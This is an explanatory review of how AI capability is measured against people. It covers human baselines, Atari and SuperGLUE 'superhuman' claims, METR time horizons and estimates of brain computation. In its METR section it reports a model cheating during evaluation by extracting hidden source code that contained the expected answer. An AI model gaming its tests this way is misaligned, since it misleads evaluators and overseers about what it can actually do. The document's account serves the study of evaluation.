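The same five people therefore give a baseline of 80% if the researchers average their scores and 94% if they use the majority answer to each question. A model that scores 90% is above human level in the first case and below it in the second. Real people tend to get the same questions wrong, so voting usually raises the baseline by less than this. On the BLiMP grammar test, the gain was about six points.

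Time and instructions also affect the result. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked people questions about images from ten existing benchmarks, and varied only how long the image stayed on screen and whether the question came before it. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| What people saw | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| The image for 80 milliseconds, then the question | 66.9% |
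| The question, then the image for 80 milliseconds | 68.7% |
| The image for as long as they liked, then the question | 75.8% |
| The question, then the image for as long as they liked | 81.0% |

The team gave the same questions to 20 models. Thirteen beat the people who glimpsed the image before reading the question, but only six beat the people who read the question first and took their time.

Even the highest of these human scores doesn't mark the limit of human performance. V*, one of the ten benchmarks, tests whether people and models can find small details in large images. Its creators reported human accuracy of 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' participants reached only 60.6% in the best condition. They saw each image at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in, so some details may have been too small to see. A model that scored 80% on V* would be about 19 points below the first human score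 and about 19 points above the second.

Readers can rarely check for such differences. Kang and colleagues also examined 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this kind. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people tested. Only one mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. The original studies may have been careful without reporting these details.

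In the position paper *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded that existing methods for setting human baselines in tests of general-purpose models are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models robustly. They drew on research into measurement and AI evaluation to build a framework for designing, carrying out and reporting baselines, then condensed it into a checklist and applied it to 115 human baselines.

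Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) had already proposed standards for such comparisons in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, a developer should report the number of participants in its human baseline, their qualifications, how it recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why. Most of these details would take one sentence each to report.

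### Six times a tester, a fifth of a champion

Atari games show how much depends on the choice of person. Researchers usually convert a program's score to a scale on which random play counts as 0% and a human player as 100%:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{model} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

The usual human is the professional games tester with about two hours of practice. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, random play scores 1.5 points and the tester scored 30.5. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, trained a program called Rainbow-IQN that scored 175.5:

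$$\frac{175.5 - 1.5}{30.5 - 1.5} = 6.0$$

The program is therefore at 600% of human level. But the world record for Breakout is 864 points, and with the record in place of the tester's score the result falls to 20%:

$$\frac{175.5 - 1.5}{864 - 1.5} \approx 0.20$$

The same calculation for two other games gives even larger differences.

| Game | Random play | Tester | World record | Rainbow-IQN | Relative to tester | Relative to record |
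|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.5 | 30.5 | 864 | 175.5 | 600% | 20% |
| Space Invaders | 136 | 1,669 | 621,535 | 7,385 | 473% | 1.2% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 243 | 6,952 | 290,090 | 6,091 | 87% | 2.0% |

Which game looks hardest for the program also depends on whose score it is compared with. Of the three games, it does worst on Ms. Pac-Man relative to the tester, but worst on Space Invaders relative to the record.

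Rainbow, an earlier version, had a median score across all the games of about 200% of the tester's level and about 4% of the record level. It beat the world record in only two games.

Averages on this scale can be very misleading when the human tester did little better than chance in a game. In Video Pinball, the tester scored only about 1,950 points more than random play, while the world record is 89 million. The record holder therefore scores 4.6 million per cent of human level on the usual scale. This one game accounts for most of the 99,300 per cent average across all the records.

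Comparing programs with human records can also mislead, because people set many of the records over several hours of play, whereas researchers usually stopped a program's game after 5 or 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit to give programs the same opportunity. Rainbow-IQN then beat the record in four games, compared with one at 30 minutes and none at 5, and in a few games it never lost.

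A world record is the best result anyone has achieved, so it is a poor measure of how well people in general perform. If the world record in Space Invaders defined human level, almost every human player would fall far short of it. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner calls the habit of judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability "anthropofabulation".

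Agent57 beat the human tester on all 57 games, but *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argued that programs were still far from superhuman because most of the world records stood. A forecaster could reasonably have considered the question settled for ordinary players, but still had a long time to wait for programs to beat the best ones.

### Superhuman scores on reading tests

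Language researchers also claimed that their systems had surpassed people. By 2023 the human baseline ranked eighth on the SuperGLUE leaderboard and 30th on SQuAD2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The best systems beat people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks. Declerck and colleagues examined how the tests worked and concluded that there was no real evidence that either the systems or people were better.

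On almost every task, people and systems had answered different sets of questions. In BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, people scored 89.0 on just 100 questions, about 3% of the test. The best of the leading systems scored 92.4 on the whole test. With so few questions, the human score has a margin of error of about six percentage points:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.89 \times 0.11}{100}} \approx 0.06$$

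The same people might easily have scored between 83 and 95 on a different 100 questions, so the system's lead of 3.4 points could be due to sampling error.

The lead on MultiRC, a set of questions about several sentences of text, was larger, at 7.8 points, partly because of errors in the answer key. In a question about what causes a change in an object's motion, the key lists "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as wrong. A careful reader is bound to lose a mark, but a system trained on many examples from the same annotators may learn some of their habits. If 5% of the answers in the key to a yes-or-no test are wrong, a perfect reader scores 95%, and a system can score higher only by reproducing some of the mistakes.

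It isn't clear how much these errors contributed overall, because Declerck and colleagues looked for them in tasks where the human scores were suspiciously low. They also suspect that pay of $3.60 an hour helps explain the systems' lead on the common-sense reading test, though nobody has repeated that test at a higher rate.

A forecaster who relied on the SuperGLUE leaderboard in early 2023 would also have mistaken ChatGPT for a step backwards, because the top systems had trained specifically for the benchmark's tasks and ChatGPT had not. ChatGPT scored 58.0 on COPA, where each question has two possible answers. People scored 100 on it, and guessing would score 50.

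Declerck and colleagues already described the popular language leaderboards as saturated. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains that a leaderboard is saturated when the top models' scores have reached a ceiling and no longer differ by a statistically meaningful amount. A saturated test can't show which of these models is better or how far any of them has surpassed people.

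Lappin (2026) reviews more recent comparisons in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*. Models now match people at judging whether sentences sound natural and surpass them at subject-verb agreement. They also do well at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but their accuracy drops when the test sentences come from a different source than the training examples.

People scored slightly higher than the best models at telling a coherent story from a series of film images, 0.50 against 0.45. More detailed instructions narrowed the gap, with people at 0.48 and the best models at 0.46. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 4.5, which are no longer the strongest available, so people may no longer be ahead.

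### When the conditions hide an ability

A test score records what somebody did on one occasion. Psychologists call this performance and distinguish it from competence, the knowledge or capacity behind it. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that people who compare humans with machines tend to overlook this distinction.

Firestone's examples come from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air, which suggests that they do know and merely have poor control of their hands. Sometimes a better test confirms the failure. Chimpanzees raised near people don't learn to speak, possibly because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and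 short phrases but never the grammar, which made it much harder to blame the vocal tract.

Firestone recommends similar adjustments for machines. Researchers can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or adapt the task to suit each.

An experiment on grammar shows how much this can matter. In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", a reader has to match "holds" with "man" and "are" with "keys". Lappin reports that Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that language models were almost perfect on shorter sentences of this type. When a phrase like "near the cabinet" came between the inner subject and its verb, the models did worse than chance. People generally did better, so the models seemed to lack part of English grammar.

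But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences, as Millière and Rathkopf explain in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024). Another researcher, Lampinen, repeated the comparison with two versions of the language model Chinchilla and put a few completed examples before each question. With two examples, the smaller version did at least as well as people and beat them on the more complex sentences. The larger version beat people on almost every type of sentence. Both improved considerably with eight examples.

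Chinchilla was also much larger than the models in the earlier study, so the examples may not explain the whole difference. The improvement from two examples to eight is clearer evidence of their effect, because only the prompt changed. Two sentences can hardly teach a model English grammar, and they contained less information than the instructions people received. They probably just made the task clear.

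The required answer format can also hide an ability. Researchers can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, or they can check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Millière and Rathkopf report that the second method often gives better results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about tests of whether a model can keep track of somebody's false belief. A model that can't answer in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right answer. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 set-up, lost memory similarly hid what GPT-6 Astra could do.

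### When a shortcut looks like an ability

Test conditions can also let a subject succeed without the ability being tested. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hooves. Official investigators judged the ability genuine in 1904. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping.

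Language models have also learned shortcuts. Declerck and colleagues describe programs that did surprisingly well at judging whether a second sentence followed from a first, even though they saw only the second. Single words in that sentence, such as negations, often revealed the answer because the crowdworkers who wrote the questions had fallen into habits. In another case, a model called BART correctly answered 76% of factual questions it had seen in training, but less than 2% of those for which neither the question nor the answer had appeared in training.

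Shortcuts can be harder to spot in newer models. Mitchell's group tested three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, on simplified ARC puzzles and asked for the rule as well as the answer. The models gave the intended rule for about 70% of their correct answers, and people did for about 90% of theirs. An unintended rule that fits every example can still be valid, so the gap doesn't show that the models were cheating. But some of their correct answers might not carry over to a puzzle where the intended and unintended rules lead to different results.

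Researchers often disagree about which explanation applies. In 2023 Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or surpassed people at several kinds of analogy, including puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?". Lewis and Mitchell then created similar puzzles using reordered alphabets. People solved these about as well as the originals, but GPT models did much worse, which suggested that the models had relied on the familiar alphabet. Webb and colleagues replied that the models could still reason by analogy. They argued that the new puzzles required counting the letters' positions, which the models did badly without a tool for running code.

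That may be right, but a determined defender could explain away almost any failure this way. The explanation is useful only if it leads to a test, such as giving the model a way to count and seeing whether it then succeeds. Researchers ran tests of this kind when they used the puppet show with babies and sign language with chimpanzees.

If a model fails because it lacks examples or memory, better software can fix that within weeks, so the failure is weak evidence that the ability is years away. A score that depends on a shortcut may fall just as quickly when people use the model for real work. Forecasters should therefore give more weight to results that hold up when researchers change the wording, the tools and the source of the questions.

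### Better baselines, new tests or mixed teams?

Wei and colleagues want to keep the human comparison but do it properly. Declerck and colleagues recommend training people well, paying them more, and publishing each person's answers so that anyone can recalculate the human baseline as an average, a vote or a best score. For questions about images, Kang and colleagues would show people the question first, set no time limit, and let them zoom in when details matter.

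Producing a good human baseline takes time and money, especially if the people have to be experts, and the result may not stay useful for long. Models passed the ARC-AGI-3 baseline in only six months. A more basic objection is that even a perfect baseline only shows how well people did on the test, not that the test measures the same thing in people and machines.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) make this objection in a paper whose title states their position: *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. Psychologists who design a test usually assume that each answer partly reflects a hidden trait:

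$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $X_i$ is the answer to question $i$, $\xi$ is the trait, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, $\alpha_i$ is the question's starting level, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Two groups' scores are comparable only if members with the same level of the trait tend to give the same answers, a property called measurement invariance. Researchers can check this by estimating $\lambda_i$ separately for people and for models. If the values differ, equal scores don't imply equal amounts of the trait.

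A model could seem to have a normal human personality even if its answers didn't depend on the questions. Suppose that it answers every question on a personality test with 4 on a five-point scale. It scores 4 for "I am outgoing" but 2 for "I am quiet", because the test reverses the score when agreement indicates the opposite trait. The average is 3, which is within the range of human averages in one large sample (2.9 to 3.7).

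This argument is convincing for personality and general intelligence. It matters less to a forecaster asking whether a program can do a particular job, because whether a translation is correct doesn't depend on what produced it. But the forecaster still needs evidence that a program that does well on the test will also do well at the job. Sühr and colleagues point out that language models' results on the bar exam attracted wide media attention, and that a US judge has since sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases generated by AI.

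AI-specific tests would be hard to build. Psychologists calibrate a test on a sample from a defined population, such as English-speaking adults, but nobody has defined the population of AI models. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many derived from a few originals, and new ones keep arriving. Sühr and colleagues accept that these are open problems. Hardt defends ordinary benchmarks by arguing that rankings of models tend to hold from one test to another even when exact scores do not. Sühr and colleagues reply that this defence works only for models with the same training data.

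AI-specific tests have a greater drawback for forecasting. A test with no human reference point could show that models are improving, but not when they will match people at anything.

Another option is to measure people and AI working together. Suppose a lawyer finds 70% of the errors in a set of contracts, a model finds 80%, and the two together find 90%. Looking only at the separate scores, one might replace the lawyer with the model, but the joint score shows that the lawyer improves on what the model does alone. If the pair found only 75%, the lawyer would be making the result worse.

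Such experiments are slow and expensive, and the results depend on how good the participants are at using AI. The main objection is that a team's score doesn't show when AI will be able to do the work alone, so a forecaster still needs the model's own score. The difference between the two scores would be worth tracking from year to year, because when it reaches zero the person no longer improves the result.

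## Is human working time a sound measure of AI ability?

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person, then works out the length of task a model can complete. Forecasters rely heavily on the chart of these results. It is a fairly good guide to how fast models improve on a given set of tasks, but a poor guide to when a model will match a human worker.

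### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability. If its 50% horizon is one hour, it should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour. (Forecasts based on the brain's computation use "horizon" for something else.) Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure and calculated it in four steps:

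1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from a list of four files. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster.
2. They had skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.
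3. They ran each model about eight times on each task and recorded every attempt as a success or a failure.
4. They fitted an S-shaped logistic curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.

The curve can be written as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve means finding the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most likely. In an invented example, a model tries 20 tasks of each of five lengths, and a curve with $h$ = 60 minutes and $\beta$ = 1 fits the results closely.

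| Human time | Tasks completed | Curve's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 19 of 20 | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| 16 hours | 1 of 20 | 6% |

This model's 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. The general formula for the 80% horizon is

$$h \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

so a flatter curve moves the two horizons further apart. With $\beta$ = 0.7, the 80% horizon would be only about 8 minutes.

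The questions and answers in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* address some common misreadings of time horizons. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for two hours. The chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% for each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many people could share out 1,000 one-hour maths problems, so solving them all doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task.

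### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the best models' horizon had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate.

METR (2026) then enlarged the set to 228 tasks. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, with an interval of 107 to 161. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. METR thinks the new set has a slightly different mix of difficulty. Doubling time therefore depends on the tasks as well as the models, and forecasters shouldn't treat a shorter or longer doubling time as a change in AI progress unless the tasks stayed the same.

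The next table gives METR's estimates with the larger set. Its figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are the ones METR's Ajeya Cotra quotes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
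| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

An interval of 5.3 to 66 hours is too wide to rank the strongest models. It is wide because the set contained few tasks that those models still failed. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

Cheating also made time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than it had from any other public model in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. By September, METR (2026) was testing Claude Opus 5.5 on only five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly.

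METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. The new set includes much longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates.

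### Whose hour is it?

The original human times come from 522 successful attempts on 148 tasks, an average of about 3.5 per task. The researchers estimated the times for another 21 tasks. The people timed had about five years' relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

On tasks longer than a minute or so, these professionals failed 272 of their 558 attempts, and METR left those failures out when it calculated how long tasks take people. Suppose ten people try a task, four finish in two hours, and six give up after five hours. METR would call this a two-hour task, though a typical person needs longer. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) took failed attempts into account and got horizons 28% to 47% longer, so METR may be underrating the models on this point. A 50% success rate is also closer to skilled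 human performance than it sounds, since the professionals succeeded only about half the time.

A larger problem makes the models look better than they are. The professionals METR timed were new to each problem. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters using a few real fixes to METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. At those rates, an hour of METR's human time is 3 to 12 minutes for somebody who knows the project. METR accepts this and advises reading a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer.

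METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the enlarged set that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. METR (2026) later compared estimates with measured times where it had both, and concluded that 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at 8 hours could therefore take 2 hours or 32. The tasks with the longest estimates are probably shorter than estimated, because overestimated tasks are more likely to be among them. Correcting for noise might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

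Most of these errors affect the level of the horizon much more than its growth. If every human time is twice what it should be, every model's horizon is also twice what it should be, but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a consistent error in human times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The estimated growth rate could be wrong if the error varies with task length. This would happen if METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check without more data.

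Even when human working time is measured accurately, it can be an uneven scale for AI ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold step. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was above it, so some of the rapid growth between them may come from the uneven scale.

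### How a better record can lower the horizon

METR also tested its choice of curve. When it counted Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve fitted to a strong model predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few careless errors there flatten the whole curve and lengthen the estimated horizon. Other reasonable curves changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

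That choice could also let companies inflate their results. Only about 14 tasks in the original set take people between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, according to *How to game the METR plot*. Most of these are security puzzles or machine learning exercises with public descriptions, so a developer could train for them. METR checked for this by recalculating the results without the public tasks, about 15% of the set. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, or almost five hours, to just over 7 hours, mostly because of a handful of machine learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

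Measuring time horizons on other tasks gives similar growth rates but very different horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to a separate benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. On that benchmark, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 38 hours, three times METR's figure, and horizons double about every five months. METR also found exponential growth in several other fields, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. No single horizon can therefore represent "AI ability", even if growth rates are fairly similar across tasks.

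### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with full instructions and a definite standard of success, which much real work lacks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, though they improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks. When the paper came out, the best models had horizons of about an hour on software tasks but couldn't reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant.

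Automatic scoring also misses faults that matter to an employer. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, the software's maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the automatic tests, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The rejected code works but is poorly written or breaks the project's conventions.

In 2025 METR tested the effect of AI on real work in a randomised trial. Experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks they did with AI than on tasks they did without it, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. METR's figures for contractors and maintainers suggest one reason. A model with a one-hour horizon can often do a task that takes a newcomer an hour. But a developer who knows the code might do it in a few minutes, which could be less time than it takes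 to write the request and check the answer.

The slowdown result is now out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which newer models sped developers up, though METR no longer trusts the method to show by how much. Some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, because they didn't want to do that work without AI. The study was left with tasks on which AI helped less, so it probably underestimated the gain. Many developers also now run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task is a poor measure of how much they finish in a day.

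A more recent comparison, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), still finds a large gap between tests and work. It uses data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside the two companies. By Faisal's account, the 80% horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's chart to the same models gives roughly 9 and 6 hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

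These ratios are uncertain. METR had not measured the longer horizons, so Naam inferred them from the models' scores on an index of many benchmarks. METR and the companies may also count human time differently. If the companies' figures measure the time of engineers who know their own systems, adjusting by METR's factor of 5 to 18 would reduce OpenAI's gap from 33 to about 2 to 7. But OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its staff than on METR's original tasks, so at least part of the gap is real.

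The measure's weakness is clearest on tasks that depend on judgment. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. They are improving on tasks like these, though. Faisal reports that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model was clearly below it a year earlier. There are too few such tasks to estimate a doubling time. The research group Epoch AI found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models on them, and warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

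### Extending the line

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's task set "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. A forecaster must choose a decisive horizon, a success rate and a growth rate to turn the trend into a date. Kwa and colleagues chose a working month, or 167 hours, at 50% success, and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The table below starts from GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and treats its working week as a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The last row assumes that the 80% horizon is a fifth as long.

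| Decisive horizon | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 3.6 months | Date if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month at 50% | 2.1 | spring 2027 | late 2027 |
| A working year at 50% | 5.6 | spring 2028 | around the start of 2030 |
| A working year at 80% | 8.0 | early 2029 | spring 2031 |

The dates in the table span four years, though they all rest on the same estimate of what models can do today. METR's data doesn't show which row matters. A forecaster who thinks AI will transform research once it can do month-long projects will use the first row, and one who expects companies to need reliable year-long work will use the last.

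Forecasts of the horizon itself have been both too high and too low. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that very fast progress might have produced an 8-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5 fell far short. In January 2026, Cotra extended the trend and gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, Cotra thought the forecasts for software were much too conservative, and by November METR's estimate was about a working week. The tasks had changed in the meantime, so the comparison isn't exact, but the long-run trend does seem to have been too slow.

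*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates AI research, assumed faster than exponential growth, with each doubling taking less time than the last. People who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, so later doublings may need less new skill. But this assumption has a drastic effect on the date. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time, the total for any number of doublings never exceeds

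$$\frac{3.6}{1 - 0.9} = 36 \text{ months}$$

The curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon in three years. METR found that a plain exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which also becomes infinite at a fixed date.

So far, models' time horizons have been shorter than *AI 2027* projected. A commenter replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out that the scenario's curve showed an 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025, when GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes that August. Opus 4.6 reached only a little over an hour in February 2026. However, the scenario may have underestimated how quickly research would speed up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards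 Potential RSI in 2027*, puts this speed-up several months ahead of the scenario. If so, models began to speed up research before they had the horizons that the scenario projected. The AI Futures Project has since produced a new model, and a METR researcher has published a simpler version that forecasts the near-complete automation of AI research.

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold a year, so a constant 33-fold gap, the size Naam found at OpenAI, would delay these dates by only about 18 months. But Naam also found that the horizon on OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated trend. If that continues, the gap will widen and a fixed delay won't correct the forecast. Forecasters interested in jobs would then need to extrapolate from the trend in real work, for which there are only a few months of data.

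## How much computation does a brain perform?

Long before they could extrapolate time horizons, forecasters tried to predict when human-level AI would arrive by estimating how fast a computer would have to be to match a brain. One widely used estimate is that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is probably enough. Other reasonable methods give answers a thousand times lower or a million times higher. None of these estimates measures how hard it would be to program such a computer.

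### Why nobody can measure it

Engineers can count a chip's FLOP because they built the chip to do arithmetic. A neuron, by contrast, receives chemical signals at thousands of junctions, called synapses, and these signals raise or lower its voltage. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a pulse, or spike, which travels to other neurons. Nothing in this process corresponds to adding or multiplying two stored numbers, so a FLOP figure for the brain describes how much arithmetic a computer would need to do the same job.

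*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares asking how much computation a brain performs to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. The bridge question has no single answer, but an engineer can work out how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge across the same river. The report likewise looks for a speed that would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software. The minimum speed could be much lower, because a good program might work in a way that no brain does.

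The answer also depends on how closely the computer has to copy the brain. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated how much computation it would take to simulate a human brain at different levels of detail. The middle three figures below also appear in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, and Carlsmith gives the other two.

| What the simulation copies | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
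| The combined activity of groups of neurons | $10^{15}$ |
| The spikes of individual neurons | $10^{18}$ |
| The detailed electrical behaviour of each cell | $10^{22}$ |
| The cells' metabolism | $10^{25}$ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | $10^{43}$ |

In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants seemed to think that the level of detail needed to emulate a brain lay somewhere between spikes and metabolism. The computation required at those two levels differs by a factor of ten million, and people who attend such workshops are not a random sample of neuroscientists.

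Experiments haven't settled how much computation a brain performs. Researchers can't record all of a neuron's inputs at once, and they don't know what task most brain circuits perform, so they can't check whether a simplified model performs it. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations.

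### Counting spikes

The most common method treats each spike that reaches a synapse as a small piece of computation:

$$\text{FLOP/s} = \text{synapses} \times \text{spikes per synapse per second} \times \text{FLOP per spike}$$

Carlsmith uses these inputs:

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | $10^{14}$ | $10^{15}$ |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
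| **Result in FLOP/s** | $10^{13}$ | $10^{17}$ |

The first two inputs are each uncertain by a factor of 10 and the third by a factor of 100, so the high result is 10,000 times the low one.

Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several earlier estimates used similar rates. But Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, so the true average is probably lower.

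The low figure of one FLOP per spike assumes that a spike only adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage, which a computer can do with one addition. The high figure allows for more complicated effects. Another researcher, Rahul Sarpeshkar, budgeted 40 FLOP for the way a synapse's response changes over about 20 milliseconds, and Carlsmith added a margin for anything else the simple model misses.

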